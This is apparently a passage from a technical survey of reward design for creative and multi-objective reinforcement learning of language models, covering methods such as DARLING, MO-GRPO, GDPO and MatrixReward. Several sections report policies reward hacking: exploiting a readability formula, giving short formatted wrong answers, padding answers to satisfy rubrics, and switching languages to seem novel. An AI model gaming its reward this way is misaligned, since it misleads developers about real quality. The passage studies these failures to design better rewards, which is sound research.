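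Absolute ratings become steadier with more raters. Ismayilzada and colleagues assembled a dataset of over 200,000 human responses to more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, with each response rated by two to 75 people. They dropped raters whose scores carried little information and combined the remaining scores on a scale from 10 to 50, but still converted the ratings into preference pairs.

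### A judge that compares two drafts

The generative reward model in *UniCreative* works in two steps. First, a critic model writes five criteria for the prompt. For a wedding blessing, these were emotional resonance, creativity, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and beauty of language. For a scary story, they might include atmosphere and a plot twist. A judge then uses the prompt and the criteria to pick the better of two drafts.

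Wei and colleagues trained the judge on about 43,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings. They swapped the order of the two texts in a pair half the time so that the judge would not learn to favour one position.

During GRPO training, the policy writes six drafts for each prompt. The program compares each draft with one of the other five, chosen at random, and gives it +2 if it wins and −2 if it loses, so the comparison doesn't require a human-written example. But the reward is noisy. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best draft has a 20% chance of being compared with the best one and getting −2.

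The reward also includes two penalties. A draft loses 5 points for planning a short text or failing to plan a long one, and up to 5 more for an unsuitable length. A winning draft with the wrong format gets 2 − 5 = −3, which is less than a losing draft gets with the right format, so the policy is likely to learn the format before it learns to write better.

The training reward doesn't measure whether the writing improved, because the policy's drafts are compared with each other, so wins and losses cancel out on average however good the drafts become. With penalties added, the average should never rise much above zero. But it reached about 0.3 for the two larger policies, which suggests that the judge still favoured one position or that the training differed from the description.

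On held-out pairs of Reddit stories, training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 68.8% to 80.7%. The paper describes this as agreement with other language models, but its figures for those models exactly match their published accuracy at predicting Reddit votes, so the 80.7% almost certainly measures agreement with the votes too.

The 8-billion-parameter policy's score on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4 overall and from 73.7 to 80.8 in the literature and art category. WritingBench has 1,000 writing tasks, and a language model trained as a critic scored the responses. On the greetings, the share rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, but much of that gain may come from the format penalty. Before training, the policies tended to plan even very short texts. For example, one response to a request for a single slogan was a six-point plan followed by an essay.

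### Rubrics written for each prompt

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, kept absolute scores but gave them a more definite meaning. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter language model builds a rubric in three steps:

1. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the task and explains how to recognise each one in a text.
2. It merges those that overlap and keeps five to eight.
3. It describes five to eight levels of performance for each quality, with two possible scores per level.

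The same language model then grades every draft against the rubric. If $s_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $s_k^{\max}$ is the highest possible score, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

This formula gives more weight to qualities with more levels. Suppose a story gets 8 out of 10 for plot and 8 out of 16 for imagery. The reward is 16/26, or about 0.62, whereas equal weights would give 0.65. Imagery counts for more only because its rubric has eight levels and the one for plot has five.

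Zhao and colleagues built rubrics for 19,000 prompts. They used about 15,000 for supervised training, in which the policy learned to imitate the best of five drafts, and the rest for reinforcement learning. The policy also receives the rubric before it writes. A separate 4-billion-parameter model generates rubrics for new prompts.

The table shows WritingBench scores for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The simple rubrics came from a single request to the same language model.

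| Training | Overall | Literature and art |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Supervised, no rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Supervised, simple rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Supervised and reinforcement, simple rubrics | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Supervised, three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Supervised and reinforcement, three-step rubrics | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Overall, how the rubrics were built mattered more than reinforcement learning. The three-step rubrics added 0.097 at both stages, while reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric.

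Some of the improvement comes from giving a model a good rubric, which requires no training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 with its ordinary answers and 0.864 after revising them using rubrics from the 4-billion-parameter model. The other models in the main comparison were not given rubrics, so part of *Writer-R1*'s lead over them comes from the difference in instructions.

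Four experts also graded anonymised answers. The average score they gave rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are nearly as large as the ones on WritingBench, so the improvement there wasn't merely a product of automatic grading. But the experts used the same criteria and scale as the language models that graded the answers, which probably made the two groups more likely to agree.

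These rubrics measure good writing in general, including financial reports and legal documents, so the results provide little evidence about originality. A rubric written in advance can include a criterion for an unexpected ending, but it can't describe an ending nobody has thought of. It is also applied to each draft separately, so six copies of the same good story would all score well.

### Rewards for differing from other samples

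DARLING, a method from Meta, addresses that repetition directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply an answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the policy's other answers to the same prompt:

$$r_i = q_i \times \frac{\text{number of other answers with a different meaning}}{n - 1}$$

Here $q_i$ comes from an ordinary reward model and $n$ is the number of answers. A small classifier, trained on human labels, predicts whether two answers mean the same thing. In the paper's example, the policy writes four jokes about programming, two of which make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so it keeps 2/3 of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full scores. A "bug" joke with a quality of 0.9 would then get 0.6 and rank below a non-"bug"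 joke with a quality of 0.7.

Multiplying quality by variety can reward repetition, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero and can be negative. If a joke's quality score is −3, for example, repeating it can raise the reward to −2. Developers can shift all the scores so that none is negative, but the size of the shift changes how much variety counts.

Li and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight answers to each. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o judged the creative-writing win rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the story rating, which works like a chess rating. The last column shows how many answers differed in meaning when the policy responded to the same prompt several times.

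| Policy | Creative-writing win rate (%) | Story rating | Different answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety, and DARLING restored it. DARLING's gain in win rate probably comes from leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, since quality-only training with that one change reached 68.1%. That training still produced only 2.28 different answers, so the variety comes from the diversity reward.

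More varied answers can be worse in other ways. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and no explanation, the original 70-billion-parameter model replied "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named three different shops in four answers but justified each choice at length.

Creative Preference Optimization uses diversity differently. It changes DPO by giving each preference pair a weight, which depends on the preferred answer's diversity $\delta$, novelty $\nu$, surprise $\xi$ and quality $\gamma$:

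$$\mathcal{L} = (\lambda_d \delta + \lambda_n \nu + \lambda_s \xi + \lambda_q \gamma)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the $\lambda$ values control which qualities count. The scores don't change which answer wins a pair, but the policy learns more from pairs whose winner is unusual. The program calculates the scores from human answers before training, so nothing penalises the policy for learning one unusual answer and repeating it.

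Ismayilzada and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies on 42,058 pairs. The policies scored higher than GPT-4o on novelty, surprise and diversity, but these scores were calculated with the same formulas used in training. In a blind test, people compared answers for overall creativity, and the version trained on novelty, surprise and diversity without the quality score beat every baseline. The test supports the method in general, but it had only 320 comparisons across four prompts and 20 pairings of models. That is about 16 per pairing, too few to rank the method's versions reliably.

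Ordinary DPO on the same pairs already outperformed the commercial models on these measures. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the human creativity ratings, and the added weights increase it.

### How well reward models predict readers' taste

All these methods need some judge of quality, and two benchmarks from 2025 test how well reward models can judge it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. The stories in each pair must differ clearly in votes, and the winner must have been posted later, so that its lead can't come from having had more time to collect votes. The benchmark also balances story lengths, because the longer story had won 65% of the time.

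*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts in eight genres. Eleven trained annotators rated texts from 0 (flawed or off topic) to 3 (creative enough to publish). The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. They also removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes.

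| Type of judge | LitBench accuracy (%) | WritingPreferenceBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scalar reward model | 78 (best) | 52.7 (average of four) |
| Generative, verdict only | 78 (best) | not tested |
| Generative, with reasoning | 72 | 64.6 (average of three) |
| LLM judge | 73 (best) | 53.9 (average of 14) |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that predicting taste may require written reasoning, and highlights a score of 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best scalar model's 62.6%. The scalar average is also doubtful, because two of the four scalar models, one of them a reward model for mathematics, have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

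On *LitBench*, reasoning lowered accuracy, and scalar models did as well as any other kind. The main difference from WritingPreferenceBench seems to be the training data. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on tens of thousands of story preferences, while the models tested on WritingPreferenceBench were general-purpose or built for other tasks. A scalar model can evidently learn a good deal about taste from suitable examples.

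What a reward model learns from Reddit stories may not transfer well to machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance on the machine-written ones.

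Neither benchmark isolates creativity. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs, reports that the annotators rated creativity, style and emotional effect separately. But the accuracies above measure only whether a model chose the text that people preferred overall. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) similarly criticizes story reward models for returning a score or a winner without explaining why one story is better.

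The more recent *EnGRICH* still tests its critique-writing models on *LitBench*, showing them each pair in both orders. A much larger dataset, CreativePreferences, appeared in October 2026 with *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. It has 317 million preference judgements on 2.8 million texts, covering 42 tasks in seven fields, so researchers can compare preferences in, say, humour and mathematics.

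### When a creative answer also has to be true

Creativity in a lesson depends on the facts in a way that creativity in a story doesn't. In *EduAlign*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one 32-billion-parameter reward model to score answers to educational questions from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, personalization and creativity. The model writes the three scores as text, so it doesn't need a separate output head for each.

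GPT-5 wrote and graded 12,390 training examples across 330 combinations of subject, age group and task, starting from criteria that experts gave in interviews. After each round, it revised both the instructions for writing examples and the descriptions of the scores. The team added 15,000 poor answers from small models.

Ten experts then rated 500 answers to questions that the reward model had not seen in training. The correlation between its creativity scores and the experts' most common rating was 0.89, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on unrevised examples. The correlation was 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.84 for personalization. Creativity is usually the hardest quality to rate, but it had the highest agreement.

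Under the rubric, an answer gets 5 for creativity if it offers several approaches, original insights, stimulating questions and organised steps, and 1 if it gives a direct answer with little to explore. Graders can recognise most of these features without deciding how original an idea is. A short, correct reply to a simple question could get a 1, even if the student wanted nothing more.

Factual accuracy has no separate score and counts mainly toward helpfulness. Under the scoring instructions, however, "factual errors may affect more than one dimension" when they make advice misleading, impractical or unsuitable for the learner. Suppose an answer proposes an inventive experiment to show that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum. The experiment can't work because both fall at the same rate. If the error lowers both helpfulness and creativity from 5 to 3 while personalization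 stays at 5, the average falls to 3.67. If it lowered only helpfulness, the average would be 4.33.

This double penalty is reasonable for a lesson, because an experiment that can't work is not a useful new idea. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, since a low creativity score could mean the answer was either conventional or wrong. It would also be a poor rule for fiction, where an impossible experiment might be the best part of the story.

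In a test with 200 questions, experts gave the original 7-billion-parameter policy an average of 3.12 for creativity. After training with this reward model, the average rose to 3.95 with ordinary GRPO and 4.09 with *EduAlign*'s own algorithm. Helpfulness also rose, from 4.58 to 4.73 and 4.79 respectively, so the policies did not become more creative by giving less reliable guidance.

### Odd writing, average taste and machine prose

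A reward for novelty may simply produce strange writing. When Li and colleagues replaced their meaning classifier with a count of word sequences that no other answer used, policies working on mathematics problems often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Both changes made the wording unusual without producing a new solution.

Comparing meanings instead of words removes the easiest tricks, and multiplying by quality gives a strange answer little reward if its quality score is low. This protection depends on the quality model, however, and general-purpose reward models are poor judges of taste. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their policies were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't call for it. Their data includes tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for harmful ideas.

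Another objection is that training on pooled preferences averages away individual taste. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss will score the plain version about 0.4 points higher, and best-of-N selection will then choose it every time, so the 40% never get the prose they prefer. The datasets make this worse by filtering out disagreement. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained only on examples whose raters fully agreed, and acknowledge that this may hide real differences between people.

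Fein and colleagues reply that taste is less individual than it seems. They cite research in which expert writers ranked poems and stories similarly, and they note that the reading lists for creative-writing courses overlap heavily. This is fair evidence for some shared standards, but Reddit votes may not reflect them, since the site's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Diversity rewards partly help, because they give readers with unusual tastes several different drafts to choose from.

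The most serious objection is that LLM judges may prefer machine-written prose. In Meta's work on expert-aligned rubrics, they preferred machine-written sections of scientific papers to the published originals. If they have the same preference in fiction, a policy could earn higher scores by sounding more like a language model. Most of the evidence for *UniCreative* and DARLING comes from LLM judges, so the two methods' gains in quality are less certain than DARLING's gain in variety.

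Human experts who graded *Writer-R1*'s answers confirmed most of its improvement, but they compared its writing only with that of other language models. A stronger test would mix in work by good human authors and ask readers, without a rubric, which pieces they would choose to keep reading.

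## Training a language model on several rewards at once

To train a language model on accuracy and creativity together, developers have to combine each answer's separate scores into one signal that makes the answer more or less likely. The simplest way is to add the scores, but the quality whose scores vary most then dominates the sum. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a request for a lively account of how bees make honey, and each answer gets an accuracy score of 0 or 1 and a creativity score from 0 to 10. An inaccurate answer can then get a higher total than an accurate one by scoring a few points more on creativity.

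| Answer | Accuracy | Creativity | Sum | Sum minus mean | Sum after standardising each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False and dull | 0 | 2 | 2 | −3.5 | −2 |
| False but creative | 0 | 8 | 8 | +2.5 | 0 |
| True and creative | 1 | 8 | 9 | +3.5 | +2 |
| True but dull | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | 0 |

The sums average 5.5, so training reinforces the false but creative answer, which scores above the average, and discourages the true but dull one, which scores below it. GRPO also divides each sum's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, but this doesn't change the signs or the order of the differences.

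The last column shows the total after standardising each reward, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and creativity has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the scores for both become −1 and +1. The false but creative answer and the true but dull one now both get 0.

### Standardising each reward

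Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed this change to GRPO. If answer $i$ has reward $r_{ik}$ on dimension $k$, and that dimension has mean $\bar{r}_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ in the group, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k}{s_k}$$

The MO-GRPO paper also proves how much each reward influences ordinary GRPO. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. In the honey example, this gives 0.16 for accuracy and 0.99 for creativity. With MO-GRPO, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{K}$ for each of the $K$ rewards, or 0.71 when there are two.

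In one experiment, small language models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to exploit the readability formula, which gives high scores to simple English. MO-GRPO raised readability less, to 0.69, but also raised accuracy slightly, to 0.66. GPT-4o mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, but preferred the GRPO model's to the original's only 35.6% of the time.

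Repairing the faulty reward worked about as well. In English-to-Chinese translation, GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5% when Ichihara and colleagues penalised text that wasn't Chinese. MO-GRPO reached 74.0% with the same penalty. Standardising the rewards with fixed means and standard deviations from earlier data also prevented the hacking, so putting rewards on comparable scales seems to matter more than recalculating those statistics for every group.

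NVIDIA's version, from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, adds a weight $w_k$ for each reward and a second standardisation over the whole training batch $B$:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \frac{r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k}{s_k}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_B(A)}{\operatorname{std}_B(A) + \epsilon}$$

The second step keeps the advantages about the same size however many rewards there are.

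The paper's main argument for GDPO is that GRPO discards information. Suppose a group of two answers is scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer passes a single check and the other passes none, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, the same as if the better answer had passed both. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so training reinforces the better answer more strongly when it passes both checks.

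In a test of calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, the researchers rewarded a small DeepSeek model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition, the model solved 29.8% of problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of answers that were too long fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO therefore shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

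Standardising can also amplify noise. If the creativity scores in the honey example were 4.9, 5.1, 5.1 and 4.9, the last column of the table would be exactly the same, even though a difference of 0.2 may mean nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports four failed attempts to use GDPO. It attributes the first failure to five rewards diluting the signal for correctness. One of the other attempts ran out of memory, so the method may not be responsible for every failure.

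Results for image generation are more encouraging. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either faithfulness to the prompt or human preference lowered the other score, while GDPO raised both.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

A developer may not want the rewards to have equal influence. In the honey example, standardising stops training from favouring the false but creative answer, but doesn't make it favour the true but dull one. A larger weight on accuracy would do that.

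However, no choice of weights can express the rule that creativity counts only if the answer is true. Creativity's weight would have to be zero when comparing two false answers and above zero when comparing two true ones, but the same weight applies to both comparisons.

Some compromises can never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose one draft of a story scores 10 for style and 0 for creativity, a second scores 0 for style and 10 for creativity, and a third scores 4 for both. With equal weights, their averages are 5, 5 and 4. With any other weights, one of the first two drafts averages more than 5, while the third still averages 4. A rule that ranks each draft by the lower of its two scores would choose the third.

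GDPO standardises the scores first, but this doesn't remove these limits because it still adds the scores up. A reward model with a gating network, such as ArmoRM, can choose different weights for a poem and a museum label, but it also adds the scores for each prompt.

### Why the easiest reward wins

A policy trained on a weighted sum can also raise its total reward while getting worse at the hardest quality. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics with equal rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards. Once most answers in a group are like this,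 training has few correct ones to reinforce.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) proves a similar result for a simple case with two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose a policy always succeeds when it tries to write a creative answer, but only 60% of the time when it tries to write an accurate one, and no answer is both. If each success earns a reward of 1, attempts at creativity earn 1 on average and attempts at accuracy earn 0.6. Training then moves the policy towards creativity, even if it initially preferred accuracy.

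Reducing the weight on creativity may not reduce its effect on training. Suppose that on a hard question all four answers are false and only one is creative. With a creativity weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their small standard deviation, which gives the creative answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as with a weight of 1.

Changing a reward's weight can have little effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.5, the share of answers that were too long barely changed. The policy clearly started writing more long answers again only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

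### Minimum requirements and constraints

A developer can instead give credit for creativity only if an answer passes a check on accuracy. Li and colleagues use a reward of this kind, called Trust-Anchored Gating. With accuracy as the requirement, it is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} \, \frac{1 + \lambda \, r_{\text{cre}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and creativity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both false answers about honey get 0. The true but dull answer gets 0.6, and the true and creative one gets 0.9. The group's mean is 0.375, so training reinforces only the two true answers.

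A constraint is a looser kind of requirement. The developer asks for as much creativity as possible while average accuracy stays above a target $c$. The usual method trains on

$$r = r_{\text{cre}} + \mu \, (r_{\text{acc}} - c)$$

and raises $\mu$ whenever average accuracy is below the target. This is still a weighted sum, but with a weight that changes during training. It also applies to the average rather than to each answer, so a policy with a 90% target can meet it while one answer in ten is creative and false.

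Li and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics problems. In one test, they added a reward for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, they added a deliberately faulty reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. "Solved" is the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct.

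| Training reward | Solved with brevity reward (%) | Average length (tokens) | Solved with faulty reward (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 22.0 | 9 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% added reward | 21.3 | 9 | 61.6 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Constraint | 22.2 | 9 | 4.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Added reward only if correct | 58.1 | 175 | 63.2 |

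A nine-token answer is a guess with no reasoning. Only the last method made solutions much shorter while keeping most of the accuracy. The 90% weight on correctness helped counteract the faulty reward here, but a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with the same weights solved only 4.0% of problems.

Taking the lower of the two rewards fails for a different reason. A correct answer of 300 tokens gets 0, the same as a wrong one, so the policy earns a reward only for answers that are both short and correct. The minimum requirement must therefore apply only to accuracy, so that a correct but dull answer still earns some reward.

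A requirement can also be combined with standardised rewards. When Liu and colleagues gave credit for length only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GDPO solved 57.7% of AIME problems, up from 53.1%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still below the original model's 85.6%.

This is strong evidence for putting correctness first when a program can check the final answer. Open-ended writing is harder, because scorers like VeriScore often reject well-supported claims. A strict correctness requirement based on such a scorer would deny credit to many true, creative answers, and it would have to be relaxed for fiction.

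### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues kept the weighted sum but adjusted its weights during training. Their method, AMRP, gives more weight to rewards that are low compared with the others, unstable, or no longer improving. It raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on three mathematics tests to 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights and 55.9% before training, but the format and length scores fell from 94% to about 70%. Using AMRP to set the weights in GDPO raised GDPO's accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2%.

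The gains almost disappeared when the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. In testing, which also used ArmoRM's scores, the average was 79.5 with AMRP and 78.9 with equal weights. The three scores are highly correlated, so there tends to be little imbalance to correct.

Adjusting weights this way also assumes that a low reward means the policy needs more training on that objective. If the reward is low because its scorer is faulty, AMRP will train the policy more strongly to satisfy that scorer.

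A language model can also choose the weights before anyone scores the answers. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, an evaluation method that does this for research reports. For each task, it sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Such weights reflect the user's request, but not whether the policy's current answers differ on those qualities.

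### MatrixReward

MatrixReward, which Shen and colleagues released in October 2026, combines weights from a language model with information about the answers themselves. For every prompt, the policy writes eight answers and a judge compares all 28 pairs on each criterion. Answer $i$'s win rate on criterion $k$ is

$$M_{ik} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{j \neq i} z_{ijk}$$

where $z_{ijk}$ is 1 if the answer beats answer $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The result is a table of eight rows and three to five columns.

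The method then calculates a second set of weights from this table. After rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1, it gives criterion $k$ a weight proportional to

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the column's standard deviation and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is its correlation with column $\ell$. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the answers well and doesn't duplicate another criterion. To get the final weights, the method mixes these with the language model's importance weights, in proportions it calculates for each group.

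Instead of adding the weighted win rates, MatrixReward finds the best and worst values in each column. These make up an ideal profile and a worst profile, which may not match any single answer. If $D_i^+$ is an answer's distance from the ideal and $D_i^-$ its distance from the worst, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

In the paper's example, a user wants a love poem about a girl who doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings won't. The response should be an original poem, express that contrast, show poetic craft and have an affectionate tone. The language model gives these criteria importance weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and the final weights are 0.29, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20. The best poem won between 82% and 93% of its comparisons on each criterion. It is 0.013 from the ideal and 0.232 from the worst, so its reward is about 0.95. The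 weakest poem's reward is 0.07.

Scoring by these distances ranks balanced answers above uneven ones with the same average when the answers are strong, but below them when the answers are weak. Suppose two criteria have equal weights and run from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. An answer scoring 0.6 on both gets 0.60 overall, while one scoring 1.0 and 0.2 gets 0.56. Among weaker answers, one scoring 0.4 on both gets 0.40, while one scoring 0.8 and 0.0 gets 0.44.

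MatrixReward doesn't require a minimum score either. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for creativity, the true but dull answer in the honey example gets 0.7. The false but creative one still gets 0.3, compared with 0 for the false and dull one.

Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each method and averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score |
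|---|---:|
| MatrixReward | 63.02 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria judged in one request | 62.23 |
| One overall verdict for each pair | 61.79 |
| MatrixReward with importance weights only | 60.24 |
| Weighted average of the win rates | 59.83 |
| GDPO on absolute scores | 55.62 |
| GRPO on one overall absolute score | 54.77 |
| AMRP on absolute scores | 52.21 |

Most of MatrixReward's lead over GRPO and GDPO comes from comparing answers in pairs. Using a single overall verdict for each pair scored only 1.2 points lower and took 0.58 billion judge tokens instead of 2.00 billion. The single verdict also beat a weighted average of separate win rates, so judging each criterion separately improved the policy only when the results were combined in a better way than averaging. Asking for all the verdicts in one request seems the best compromise, since it used 0.52 billion tokens and lost less than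 a point.

These results are also less favourable to GDPO and AMRP than those in their own papers. GDPO scored less than a point higher than GRPO, and with an older 7-billion-parameter policy both scored 38.3. AMRP did worst, but Shen and colleagues had to adapt it because it normally tracks each reward over many prompts, which is impossible when every prompt has its own criteria.

### Weighting many criteria

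When a rubric has many criteria, a quality's influence on the total score can depend on how many of them cover it. If a prompt has seven equally weighted criteria, six about facts and one about style, style determines a seventh of the total. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, looked for the effects of this by sorting the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, style and safety. As training raised the total score, the style score stopped improving. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which carried about a third of the weight within style, steadily fell.

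In response, they calculated a score for each dimension, standardised it within the group of answers, and averaged the results with equal weights. In the example above, style would then count as much as facts. They compared this method with training on the total score and with *Rubric Dropout*, which randomly leaves out some criteria. The table shows average scores late in training for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

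| Benchmark | Before training | Total score | Half the criteria left out | Equal dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

The total rubric score rose just as fast when the dimensions were weighted equally, so slower training doesn't explain the better results. The gain over training on the total score was smallest in medicine, where the criteria were already spread most evenly across dimensions. This fits the explanation that a few dimensions with many criteria had been dominating the reward. Equal weights would still be a poor choice for a medical answer in which a wrong dose matters more than tone.

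### Losses on qualities that earn no reward

A quality can also get worse because no criterion covers it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with rubrics that mostly rewarded an answer for mentioning particular points. Judges given the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Adding material to an answer raises the chance of meeting another criterion, much as filler claims raise factual precision.

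A weak grader made the problem worse. With GPT-4o mini grading the medical answers, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned criteria early in training and 65% later on. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The preference for the original model's answers remained even with a stronger grader, because accurate grading can't make up for missing criteria.

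*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found similar damage in medical consultations, where the rubric-trained policy wrote four times as much as the original model. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared 2,000 characters in. When two judges compared answers without the rubric, one preferred the original model in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all, but both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing.

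*Eat Your Precision* (2026) tested whether an additional reward could prevent these losses. A policy rewarded only for covering the rubric won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model on one set of medical prompts. A second policy was also rewarded for precision, which requires each part of an answer to be necessary and factually correct. It won 68.0% of its comparisons while covering about as much of the rubric.

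In this case, two rewards were much harder to hack than one because padding an answer lowered its precision reward. In the mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues, adding a reward for brevity had the opposite effect. The share of solved problems fell from 63.4% to 22.0%, because giving up on a problem made the brevity reward easier to earn. A developer adding a style or creativity reward should therefore check whether a false answer can earn it more easily than a true one.

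Adding more rewards doesn't solve this by itself. Li and colleagues also trained policies on correctness, brevity and negative answers at once. Policies trained on the sum of the three rewards or with *Rubric Dropout* exploited the two easier rewards and lost much of their accuracy. When those two rewards counted only for correct answers, the policies solved far more problems and still learned to be brief.

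## Do the dimension scores explain the overall score?

Suppose an answer about how bees make honey gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy, 3 for creativity and a low overall score. A reader might say the overall score is low because the answer is dull. This explanation could mean that answers with low creativity scores usually get low overall scores, or that a more creative version of this answer would score higher. If a judge's written feedback called the answer dull, the explanation could also mean that dullness was the real reason for the score.

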